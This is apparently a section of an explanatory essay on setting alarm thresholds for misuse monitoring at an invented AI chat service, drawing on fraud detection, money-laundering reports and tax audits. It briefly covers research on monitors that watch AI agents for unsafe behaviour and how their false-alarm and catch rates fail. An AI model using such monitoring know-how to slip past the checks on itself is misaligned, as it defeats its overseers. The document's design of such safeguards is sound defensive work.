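One alternative to pricing each error is to fix a budget for false alarms and catch as many incidents as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. If the invented service allows 600 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of 0.06%, it ends up at step 2 and catches 60% of incidents. This approach can also give a guarantee about the error rate that matters most. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare categories, points out that the cost-based rule gives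 no such guarantee.

The natural method, picking the lowest threshold that stays within the budget on a sample of harmless conversations, does not guarantee that the true false-alarm rate will stay within it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a budget of 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of them, because the rate in a sample is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it. Cross-validation, a common way of testing on data held back from training, did no better.

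Their solution is to sort the scores of harmless conversations that the classifier has not seen in training and choose a threshold high enough that the chance of exceeding the budget is small, say 5%. The strictest choice is the highest score in the sample. That threshold is too low only if none of the sampled conversations is in the top-scoring share that the budget allows. Keeping the chance of this below 5% takes 59 conversations for a 5% budget and about 5,000 for the invented service's 0.06% budget. Harmless conversations are easy to collect, so this is practical, although a threshold at the top of the sample may catch few harmful conversations. A larger sample lets the company choose a lower threshold with the same confidence.

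Even so, the guarantee holds only while live traffic resembles the sample. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) studied monitors that read an AI model's internal activity while it works as an agent. On one benchmark, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7–20.0% on the test data. On another, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm budget, so the procedure correctly set none. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a related method to set an alarm threshold on a running series of safety scores while a model is still writing its answer.

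Research on AI monitoring commonly sets limits on false alarms, but they are often far too loose for a large service. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares misuse monitors by their recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. At 10%, the invented service would have almost 100,000 false alarms a day. A monitor that does well at that rate may catch little at 0.06%.

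The reverse approach is to set a minimum recall and then keep the workload as small as possible. With a floor of 80%, the invented service stops at step 3 and reads 5,660 conversations a day. With a floor of 95%, it reads 55,660. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same two quantities for a language model that decides which requests to block. It treats the share of attacks let through as the risk and the share of harmless requests let through as the benefit. A recall floor suits a harm that a company has promised to keep rare, but it is harder to verify than a false-alarm budget. By the same reasoning as before, a company that sets its threshold at the lowest score among only 59 known incidents can be 95% sure of catching at least 95% of future ones. But this requires the 59 to be a random sample of all incidents, and the incidents a company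 knows about are mostly those its pipeline already catches.

A false-alarm budget and a recall floor both still imply a price for catching an incident. If the company stops at 600 false alarms a day, it passes up 25 incidents it could catch for $400 each, so it is acting as if catching one were worth less than that. If it insists on 95% recall, it pays $10,000 to catch each of the last ten incidents. Calculating these prices is a quick way to check whether a budget or floor is sensible.

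A company can also weight incidents by severity. The cost-based rule already allows for this because the harm averted can vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent payment and loses $20 if it refuses a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. Similarly, if stopping a spam run averts $50 of harm and stopping malware averts $5,000, a $2 review is worthwhile when the probability of spam is at least 4% or the probability of malware is at least 0.04%. When time is short, reviewers should start with the cases where probability multiplied by harm is highest. They should review a conversation with a 1% chance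 of malware ($50 of expected harm) before one with a 30% chance of spam ($15).

A company that cannot agree on dollar values can use points, such as 1 for spam and 100 for malware. Points are enough to decide which alerts to read first and whether one pipeline catches more serious harm than another. They are not enough to decide how many alerts to read, because that requires comparing harm with reviewers' time.

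### Net benefit

Doctors can make that comparison without mentioning money. In the prostate cancer example that Vickers and colleagues use, a doctor says that for patients like this one, "I wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer". That puts the threshold at 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A head of safety could similarly say how many harmless conversations the team should be willing to read to find one real case.

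The answer gives an exchange rate between false alarms and catches, from which one can calculate the net benefit:

net benefit = catches − false alarms × t / (1 − t)

where t is the threshold. Medical papers divide the result by the number of patients. The unit is catches, so a net benefit of 50 is as good as catching 50 incidents with no false alarms. Decision curve analysis, the method that Vickers and colleagues explain, plots this figure over a range of thresholds, because reasonable people may disagree about the right one. A current example is *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026), which considers thresholds from 5% to 30%. At 5% a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral to an expert, and at 30% about 2.3 times as much.

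For the invented service, the daily net benefit depends on how many conversations the company would read to find one incident:

| Step | Would read up to 100 | Would read up to 500 | Would read up to 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 53.9 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 28.7 | 73.8 | 84.7 |
| 4 | −466 | −16.4 | 92.2 |

Being willing to read up to 500 conversations per incident is equivalent to paying $2 for a review and valuing a catch at $1,000, so step 3 is best again. Someone who would read only 100 should stop at step 2. Step 4 makes sense only for harm so serious that reading thousands of harmless conversations to find one case seems reasonable. If two managers disagree about the threshold, a table like this shows whether the disagreement changes which step they would choose. For example, a manager who would read 300 conversations per incident and one who would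 read 3,000 would both choose step 3.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Everything so far assumes that a score of 0.2% means a 0.2% chance of harm, but real classifiers' scores often don't match the actual probability. A common measure of this mismatch is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, this error ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. The average was a poor guide to usefulness. OLMo had the lowest calibration error but also missed the most harmful items, while Llama's confidence was nearly perfectly calibrated on harmful items and very misleading on the harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

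A classifier can be good at telling safe from unsafe text and still have unreliable confidence scores. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at telling the two apart, but their confidence was less reliable than that of a new model, LLaDA-Guard, which was itself off by almost 0.09 on average. These averages cover all scores on test sets with many harmful examples, so they don't measure the error near 0.2%. Still, a company that needs to tell 0.5% from 0.02% cannot assume that a raw score will do it.

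Part of the problem is that developers usually train classifiers on sets with far more harm than live traffic contains. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the scores, which in odds is a single multiplication. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and a conversation scores 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In the invented service, the odds of harm before any check are 1 to 9,999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. That is below the 0.2% threshold, so the conversation is not worth a $2 review. The raw score would have to be at least 0.95 to reach the threshold. The correction works only if harmful conversations in live traffic resemble the harmful training examples and harmless conversations resemble the harmless ones.

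If the scores are still unreliable after that, their order may be good enough. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 10 doesn't change the ranking of patients, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told 4% and skip a biopsy he needs. When a classifier ranks well but gives extreme probabilities, Elkan advises finding the threshold by trial. The four-step table does this by having reviewers count the real incidents in each new batch, so it never treats a score as a probability. This gets expensive for low scores. In the batch that step 4 adds, reviewers would have to read 5,000 conversations on average to find one incident, so a company would have to pay for a lot of reading that finds nothing before it knew whether step 4 was worthwhile.

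### Catastrophes

The formula also gives strange answers for extreme harm. Suppose that one conversation in a billion leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, and that a review would prevent it. The expected harm is $10 per conversation, so the company should pay for a $2 review of every conversation, at $2 million a day. If the chance is one in 100 billion, the expected harm is 10 cents and reviewing every conversation wastes money. Nobody can estimate the probability of such an attack to within a factor of 100, so the rough guess that worked for ordinary harm is not good enough here.

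Severity weighting can make this worse. If the price of missing a biological weapons case is $10 billion, even a faint hint of one outranks every fraud and threat of violence, and reviewers may never get to the rest of the queue.

It seems better to take such harms out of the common calculation and give them their own recall floor and their own reviewers. The company still has to decide how much to spend, but it doesn't have to claim that a formula produced the figure. It can also make false alarms less harmful, as Anthropic did by passing blocked biology questions to a less capable model. If false alarms do little damage, the company can set a very low threshold without knowing exactly how much harm a catastrophe would do.

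The choice of measure also matters when a company compares classifiers for this purpose. Flores and colleagues show that two standard scores for probability forecasts average the loss over many possible cost ratios. The Brier score, or mean squared error, weights all ratios equally. Log loss gives more weight to extreme ratios, so it is more sensitive to rare errors with very serious consequences.

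### Costs that fall on different people

A patient deciding about a biopsy is the one who would suffer from either an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer, so it makes sense to ask what he prefers. In monitoring, the company pays for reviews, users bear the false alarms, and the victim of a missed incident may never have used the service. No one is in a position to decide for all of them how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one missed incident.

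A company will tend to count only the costs it pays itself. In the four-step table, a false alarm costs $2, the price of a review, as if users lost nothing when a stranger reads their conversation. Suppose each harmless user's loss of privacy is valued at $8. The threshold then rises from 0.2% to about 1%, and step 3 is no longer worth taking, because it prevents another $25,000 of harm but costs $10,000 in reviews and almost $40,000 in lost privacy. The company should stop at step 2. If it leaves out the $8, step 3 will look profitable, and the company will read about 5,000 more harmless conversations a day than it should.

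Adding up the harm to everyone also hides how unevenly it falls, for example when nurses and novelists trigger most of the false alarms. Gao suggests setting a separate limit on false alarms for each group, or the same limit for every group. Either approach protects small groups better than an average does, but it needs enough data on each group. In Gao's tests, several groups had too few cases to set and check a limit.

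### Prices hidden in F1 and the area under the curve

Standard performance measures also put a price on each error, usually not one that a company would choose, so a company that uses one hasn't avoided the question of price.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the clearest case. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. For the invented service, F1 is 0.375 at step 1, 0.158 at step 2 and below 0.03 after that. If 0.375 is the highest F1 it can reach, the threshold that maximizes F1 is about 19%. At $2 per review, using that threshold means valuing a caught incident at about $11.

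The implied price also changes when it shouldn't. If engineers improve the classifier until its best F1 is 0.8, the threshold becomes 40% and the value of a catch drops to $5, although the incidents are just as harmful as before. The decision to flag a conversation also depends on the others in its batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% probability, which should be flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch but not if most of the others are at 50%. And if a classifier is useless and gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximizes F1. Pramod and colleagues rejected F1 for their benchmark because, like precision, it depends on how common harm is. A weighted version lets the user decide how much precision and recall count, but, as *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) makes clear, the weight has to come from outside considerations.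 The user therefore still has to put a price on each error.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Much of its appeal is that it doesn't require choosing a threshold or deciding how bad each kind of error is. Hand showed that it is nevertheless equivalent to an average loss over many cost ratios, assuming the user always picks the best threshold for each. The weight of each ratio depends on the classifier's own scores, so comparing two classifiers by AUC can mean treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm for one and fifty times as bad for the other. Hand compares this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights.

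*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) replied that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption about thresholds. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen item, and all cost ratios are equally likely, AUC measures every classifier the same way. The paper seems to be right that AUC can be consistent, but this interpretation doesn't make AUC relevant to monitoring, because half of the thresholds would flag more than half of all traffic. AUC averages recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, while steps 1 to 3 of the invented service all lie below 0.6%.

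Gao's results show that a monitor's catch rate at a given threshold can't be inferred from its AUC. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92, which most people would call very good, but it caught none of the 38 cases of unsafe agent behavior at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the result as tentative. In two other tests with the same false-alarm limit, monitors with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 caught a useful share of the unsafe cases, 64% and 72%.

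Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used an AI model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 research conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They recommend averaging the loss over only the cost ratios that someone could reasonably hold. If managers at the invented service agree that an incident is worth between $400 and $10,000, they should compare classifiers only at thresholds from 0.02% to 0.5%.

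## Learning from fraud detection, where errors have prices

Banks have been choosing between missed cases and false alarms for decades, and they have an advantage over most AI companies because much of what they lose is already in euros or dollars. Even so, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary*, the full cost structure of a fraud detection system is complex and perhaps impossible to determine.

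### How card-fraud monitoring works

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modeled on the one their industrial partner runs every day. When someone pays by card, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit within milliseconds. Simple rules then refuse clearly fraudulent payments, such as any internet purchase from an unsecured website. These rules have to be very precise because they block payments without human review.

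The payment then goes through, but the monitoring continues. The system scores the purchase by comparing it with the card's history. Investigators write some of the scoring rules by hand. In one of the paper's examples, a rule gives a score of 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after another one on a different continent. A classifier trained on past purchases looks for patterns investigators would not think of. Investigators call the cardholder about each of the highest-scoring purchases. If the purchase was fraudulent, they block the card immediately.

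Investigators have time for very few of these calls. The researchers tested their methods on more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The larger of their two datasets had roughly 180,000 purchases a day. They and their partner assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

For those 100 cards, the company knows the truth the same day. For the others, it has to wait for customers to read their statements and dispute purchases they did not make. If nobody disputes a purchase within a set time, perhaps a month, the company counts it as genuine. Some of these labels are wrong. *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud* (Hand, 2007) mentions cardholders who don't check their statements carefully, and others who buy something and then claim the card was stolen.

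### Measuring the alerts that someone will read

If investigators can check 100 cards a day, the exact rank of the 5,000th card matters little. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore measure the share of the top k cards that are fraudulent, where k is the number investigators can check. They count cards instead of purchases because an investigator who calls a cardholder reviews all the recent purchases at once.

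On days with fewer than k fraudulent cards, even a perfect system can't reach 100% precision. The researchers correct for this by dividing precision by the highest precision possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones, precision is 40%, the highest possible is 50%, and the corrected figure is 80%. When there are fewer fraudulent cards than checks, the corrected figure equals recall. A company can calculate it only after the disputes have arrived, so it is more useful for comparing systems on past data than for managing today's queue.

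The correction matters because raw precision rises and falls with the amount of fraud. All the classifiers the researchers followed over ten months were most precise in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and did badly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. A manager who looked only at raw precision might have mistaken an increase in fraud for an improvement in the classifiers.

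Fixing the number of reviews also removes the trade-off between several objectives. At the second of its four possible thresholds, the invented service reads 660 conversations a day and finds 60 incidents. Suppose a better ranking puts 70 incidents among the top 660. Precision rises from 9.1% to 10.6%, recall from 60% to 70%, and at $2 a review the cost per incident falls from $22 to about $19. A company whose review team is always full can therefore compare classifiers by how many incidents they catch, without choosing between precision and recall. It faces that choice again when it decides how many reviewers to hire, or when some incidents are much worse than others.

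AUC, the usual measure in fraud research, can lead to choosing the wrong classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier only on purchases from cards that investigators had recently checked, and another on all purchases from a period old enough for disputes to have come in. The first had by far the lowest AUC of all the classifiers they compared, but it found more fraud among the 100 cards it ranked most suspicious than either the second or a classifier trained on both kinds of data did.

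The likely reason is that investigators mostly see purchases that look like fraud, so a classifier trained on their answers learns to tell real fraud from convincing false alarms. It ranks ordinary purchases poorly, but investigators wouldn't check those anyway. The researchers got good results by training the two classifiers separately and averaging their scores. An AI company could do the same with its reviewers' decisions, although learning only from flagged cases creates a bias.

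Recent labels are also valuable because fraud changes. In another test, the researchers joined pairs of months from different times of the year to create a sudden change in the data. After the change, precision fell by 12.5% for the classifier that relied on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the combined system.

### Counting the purchases before the alarm

Hand rejected the standard measures that banks used. The error rate and AUC rest on hidden assumptions about what each kind of error costs. He also rejected the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the score distributions of fraudulent and genuine purchases, because its ratio of those costs comes from the data instead of from the bank.

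He also described a well-known consumer credit organization that measured the share of fraudulent accounts it flagged (recall) and the share of flagged accounts that were innocent (one minus precision). Hand objected to applying these ratios to whole accounts, not to the ratios themselves. A single flagged purchase flags the whole account, so an account with enough purchases will almost certainly be flagged eventually. The same is true of a chatbot user with enough harmless conversations.

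Counting accounts also doesn't measure how quickly the bank reacts. Suppose a thief makes five purchases with a stolen card. One system raises the alarm at the second purchase and another at the fifth. Both caught the account, so they get the same recall, but the first system missed one fraudulent purchase and the second missed four.

Hand's alternative follows each account up to the first correct alarm, or to the end of the record if there isn't one, and counts purchases:

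loss = (all alarms + k × missed frauds) / (k × all frauds + all genuine purchases)

Here k is how many times worse a missed fraud is than a false alarm, not a number of cards as before. The numerator includes correct alarms because the bank has to investigate them too. The denominator is the cost of getting every purchase wrong, so dividing by it puts the result on a common scale. Hand's small example has one correct alarm, two false alarms, three missed frauds and 21 genuine purchases that the system correctly left alone. If k is 100, the loss is (3 + 300) / (400 + 23), or about 0.72.

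He proposed a second measure for a bank that can carry out only a fixed number of investigations. It counts the fraudulent purchases the bank misses when it raises exactly that many alarms, and a lower count is better. The bank then doesn't need a value for k.

An AI service could count each user's harmful conversations before the first correct alert in the same way. A pipeline that detects a malware developer on the first day does more good than one that takes a month, although both would have the same recall by user.

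Hand argued that it is not worth spending $200 million to stop $20 million of fraud. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that stopping the first half of fraud takes as much effort as stopping the next quarter, and then the next eighth. If a bank faces $100 million of fraud and each round of effort costs $10 million, the first three rounds prevent $50 million, $25 million and $12.5 million. The fourth would prevent only $6.25 million, less than it costs, so the bank should accept the last $12.5 million of fraud. Every AI company with a finite budget also accepts some harm, though few would say so publicly.

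### Fewer false alarms and larger losses

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites industry estimates that only one in five purchases flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid purchase declined within a year.

The Spanish bank BBVA provided three years of records, covering about 900 million transactions from 7 million cards. In these records, 111,897 reported frauds were matched to individual transactions, about 0.012% of the total, which is close to the base rate of the invented service.

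BBVA's existing system judged each purchase by its own details, such as the amount and the type of terminal. The researchers added the card's history, including how much and how often its owner usually spent, and in how many shops and countries. They trained a model on about 2.7 million purchases, used another 326,000 to set the threshold, and tested it on 1.85 million more. They chose the threshold with the highest precision that still caught at least 89% of frauds.

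By that standard the new model was a triumph. Precision rose from 12% to 41%. Then they added up the money:

| Version | False alarms | Missed frauds | Cost of false alarms | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €319,422 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, tuned for precision | 53,592 | 5,247 | €39,342 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
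| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €183,503 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The version tuned for precision cut false alarms by 81% and missed only about 500 more frauds, but it would have cost the bank 50% more than the old system because the frauds it missed were larger, averaging €122 each compared with €26 under the old system. Recall doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a €10 fraud and a €1,000 fraud equally.

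The researchers fixed this by multiplying each purchase's fraud probability by its amount before applying the threshold. Precision fell back to about 22%, but the total cost dropped to €255,066, about €190,000 less than with BBVA's system. The new version also produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer frauds than BBVA's system, so it would be better whatever each kind of error cost.

It is less certain to beat the version tuned for precision, because that depends on how much a false alarm costs. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of wrongly blocked purchases never go through on the same card and that the bank then loses its 1.75% fee. Wrongly blocking a €100 purchase therefore costs the bank about 88 cents on average. But the same paper cites a survey in which 26% of shoppers whose cards were declined bought less from that merchant afterwards and 32% stopped buying there altogether.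 Most of that loss falls on the merchant, and the customer is also embarrassed. The two versions would be equally good if each false alarm cost only €5.31 more than the researchers assumed.

Hand and colleagues priced false alarms differently. In their scheme, which *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk* reproduces, the cost of a false alarm is the bank's cost of analyzing the purchase and contacting the cardholder. This includes the investigator's time, which Wedge and colleagues left out, but not lost fees.

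Fraud was also much more common in the test than in BBVA's transactions as a whole. All of the test purchases came from cards that had suffered fraud at some point, and about 2.3% of those purchases were fraudulent. Across all of the bank's transactions, there are roughly 190 times as many genuine purchases per fraud as in the test. If the error rates stayed the same, precision for the version tuned for precision would fall from 41% to about 0.4%, and its smaller number of false alarms would matter much more. It would become the cheaper version with only about four times as many genuine purchases per fraud as in the test. This is a rough calculation, since other cards may well produce fewer false alarms, but it is a reason not to expect the €190,000 saving to scale up with the bank's traffic. The researchers listed an evaluation on all 900 million transactions and a live trial as next steps.

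BBVA could have recalculated each card's history only once every 35 days and still saved about €123,000. This result seems likely to apply to AI oversight too, where a service may be able to use a summary of a user's past behavior without updating it after every message.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues are wary of weighting by amount. They argue that it makes a classifier raise more false alarms to avoid missing large frauds, while investigators need alerts they can trust. The two positions are compatible if the bank ranks purchases by expected loss and sends investigators only as many as they can handle. Weighting would then change which alerts investigators see, but not how many. Some investigators might still lose patience, because if each large purchase in the queue has a 5% chance of being fraud, they will see about 19 false alarms for every real case.

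### Money laundering and the incentive to over-report

Criminals launder money by moving it through banks and businesses until it looks legitimate. American law requires banks to watch for this and to send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. Software flags unusual transactions, and bank analysts decide whether to close each alert or file a report.

Few of the alerts that banks review lead to any follow-up by law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so roughly 96% of alerts did not lead to a report, or slightly fewer if some reports covered several alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.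 At those rates, 10,000 alerts would lead to about 400 reports and 16 inquiries. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of reports further.

These figures are old, and the American ones come from an industry that wants lighter rules. The figures also understate the value of the reports, because investigators can search the reports later. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), FinCEN published an analysis of overseas investment scams in September 2026 that identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. The analysis drew on 33,904 reports, many of which may never have led to a phone call.

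Banks have a strong incentive to file too many reports. A useless report takes some staff time, while failing to report can bring a fine. If a compliance officer puts the expected penalty for a missed report at $100,000 and the cost of an unnecessary one at $50, then under the threshold formula the bank should file whenever the chance of a crime is above 0.05%. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models the effect of this incentive. In the model, when fines are too high, banks report so many harmless transactions that the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter, so raising fines can lead to less crime being detected.

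In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million. It was FinCEN's largest penalty yet against a broker-dealer and the firm's second. But the penalty was for willful violations, and Morrison Foerster sees willful misconduct as the focus of recent enforcement. An honest mistake about a single customer is probably much less dangerous to a bank than the size of that fine suggests. Compliance officers may over-report anyway, because they don't get fired for filing an unnecessary report.

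Regulators are now trying to change the incentive. Under a rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026, a bank with a properly designed program would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), banks could direct more attention to high-risk customers and less to low-risk ones. When considering a penalty, FinCEN's director would look at whether the bank gives law enforcement highly useful information and uses tools such as AI that show its program to be effective. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. These are proposals, so there are no results yet, and the fact sheet does not define how useful a report has to be.

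Usefulness is hard to judge without feedback. A fraud investigator finds out within a day whether an alert was right, but an analyst who files a suspicious activity report may never hear about it again, and so may never learn which alerts were worth the trouble. When Congress reformed the law in 2020, it asked for more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement (FinCEN, 2026).

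The analyst also can't check as freely. A bank must not reveal to a customer that it has filed a report. In September 2026 regulators clarified that the bank may ask the customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, but a launderer will have an answer ready.

AI companies that refer users to the police could end up in the same position as the banks. If a law punished them for each threat they failed to report but not for unnecessary referrals, they would have good reason to lower their thresholds for referral and leave the police to work out which threats were real.

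### Tax audits and who gets examined

Tax authorities face the same choice of objective, and their experience shows how it affects the people who are checked. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black and colleagues (2022) worked with the US Treasury and the IRS to study methods of choosing whom to audit. They had data from random audits for 2010 to 2014, which are valuable because they include people no one suspected.

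Researchers compared models that predict whether a taxpayer has underreported income with models that predict how much money is missing. Among models of the first kind, more flexible ones moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. When the models predicted the amount instead, audits moved substantially towards high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue.

Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing an extra $500, and a much richer one has a 30% chance of owing an extra $20,000. A tax authority that wants the highest share of successful audits would audit the first, but one that wants the most money per audit would audit the second, because the expected amount is $6,000 rather than $400.

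Black and colleagues also considered the cost of the audits. The IRS audits many people with low incomes by mail, which is cheap, while rich people's tax returns take more work to audit. If the mail audit in the example costs $20 and the audit of the richer person's return costs $1,000, the first recovers $20 for every dollar spent and the second only $6. Maximizing the return on each dollar can therefore push audits back towards people with low incomes, even though each of them owes little. The researchers warned that focusing narrowly on return on investment can undermine fairness between income groups.

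An AI company that minimizes cost per incident caught could do something similar without noticing. A reviewer can read a short conversation in English in a minute, but may need hours to read the records of an AI agent that worked for a day, or a long exchange in a language that few reviewers know. Ranking cases by incidents caught per dollar would favor the short conversations, so the people who wrote them would get most of the scrutiny.

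### What carries over to AI monitoring

AI misuse resembles card fraud in some respects and money laundering in others:

| | Card fraud | Money laundering | Misuse of an AI service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the harm | The amount stolen | The amount is known, but the harm of the crime behind it is hard to price | Ranges from a nuisance to deaths, often with no agreed price |
| Who notices a missed case | The cardholder | Often nobody | Sometimes a victim, who may not know that AI played a part |
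| When the truth arrives | Usually within weeks | After years, or never | Often never |
| How a reviewer can check | Call the cardholder | Ask the customer, without revealing a report | Read the conversation and the user's history |

The methods for ranking fraud alerts transfer well to AI oversight. An AI company can rank cases by expected harm, count how many of the cases reviewers have time to check are real, and count users instead of messages. It can also penalize late alerts, as Hand did. None of this requires dollar amounts. Rough severity scores would have been enough to show that BBVA's more precise model was missing the big cases.

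AI companies should also expect offenders to adapt. When British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in 2006, card fraud in Britain declined. But Hand reports that Lloyds TSB saw more fraudulent use of British cards elsewhere in Europe, where the magnetic stripe still worked, and that fraud increased at cash machines and in purchases without the card present. A drop in alerts after an AI company tightens its checks could similarly mean that offenders have given up, found a wording the classifier doesn't recognize, or moved to another company's model.

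Pricing errors works less well in AI oversight. When a bank misses a fraud, it can refund the customer, and the refund is a fair measure of the harm, but no refund makes up for an attack that a chatbot helped to plan. The telephone check doesn't carry over either. A cardholder wants to stop the thief, and so has every reason to tell the investigator the truth. A user who is planning violence has a strong motive to lie, for example by claiming to be writing a novel.

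The most misleading rule to copy would be that a case is harmless if nobody complains. It works tolerably for card fraud because most people notice when money is missing. The invented service misses 10 harmful conversations a day. If it waited a month for complaints about one day's 10, received none and labeled them all harmless, it would calculate its recall for that day as 100%. Training its next classifier on those labels would teach it to miss the same kinds of conversation.

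Some misuse of AI is similar enough to fraud that victims' complaints can reveal cases the AI company missed. A person who loses money to a scam written with a chatbot will probably report it to a bank or the police. The AI company learns that it missed the scam only if the bank or police trace it to the chatbot and tell the company.

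## Setting a separate threshold for each response to an alert

Suppose a company believes there is a 30% chance that a user is planning an attack. It can block the reply, warn the user, suspend the account or call the police. If the user is really a novelist, blocking the reply wastes a minute of her time, a suspension may cut her off from months of work, and a police report can bring armed officers to her door. The threshold for each response can be set by dividing the harm from a false alarm by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. A false alarm does much more harm with some responses than with others, so one pipeline needs several thresholds.

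### From a blocked reply to a police report

The ratios in this table are invented, but the thresholds follow from them:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the reply | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Suspend the account | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Report the user to the police | 9 to 1 | 90% |

With these ratios, the company would block the 30% user's reply and suspend the account but not call the police. The threshold for a warning would probably be between 1% and 20%.

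A ratio of 1 to 4 means that the company will wrongly suspend up to four people to stop one real offender, so it can suspend a user when an alert has at least a 20% chance of being real. In the invented service, a classifier followed by a second check left 81 real cases and 100 false alarms a day, so each remaining alert had a 45% chance of being real on average. The rule would therefore allow the company to suspend all 181 users without anyone reading their conversations. Anyone who finds 100 wrongful suspensions a day unacceptable doesn't accept the 1-to-4 ratio. For a police report, 45% is far too low, so a person has to read the conversation and find stronger evidence first. Before the second check, only 0.9% of the classifier's alerts are real, which on average is too low to justify even blocking a reply.

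When there are several possible responses, the harm counted for a miss should include only what a response prevents beyond the next milder one. Suppose that blocking a reply does 1 point of harm to an innocent user and prevents 99 points of harm by a guilty one. Suspending the account does another 25 points of harm and prevents another 100. Calling the police does 900 more and prevents 100 more. These steps give the thresholds in the table. A company that compared a police report with doing nothing would set the threshold at 926 / (926 + 299), or 76%. It would then report a user with an 80% chance of guilt, although suspending the account would lead to less harm overall.

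The threshold also depends on the type of harm. Banning a spammer stops most of the spam, so the police could add little. Banning someone who plans a shooting prevents much less, because they can still carry it out without the chatbot. If a police report in such a case prevented another 10,000 points of harm instead of 100, the threshold for reporting would fall from 90% to about 8%.

Some responses are so mild that a company can apply them to users it has no reason to suspect. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even when nothing suggests violent intent, as Constantin reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). Users of any age will get less detail about past mass attacks. The threshold for these limits is effectively zero. They mostly affect curious teenagers and students of history, and the loss to each is small.

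OpenAI is also adding responses between a refusal and a ban. A company that can only ban a user or call the police will often do too little or too much. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI closes their teenager's account over violence. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom it can notify when the user may need support.

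### Disagreement about the ratio

Suppose two managers read the same conversation and agree that there is a 30% chance of an attack. One considers a wrongful police report nine times as bad as a miss, so her threshold for calling the police is 90%. The other considers a miss four times as bad as a wrongful report, so his is 20%. He wants to call the police and she doesn't. Rereading the conversation won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the probability. If the chance were 10%, neither would call, and if it were 95%, both would.

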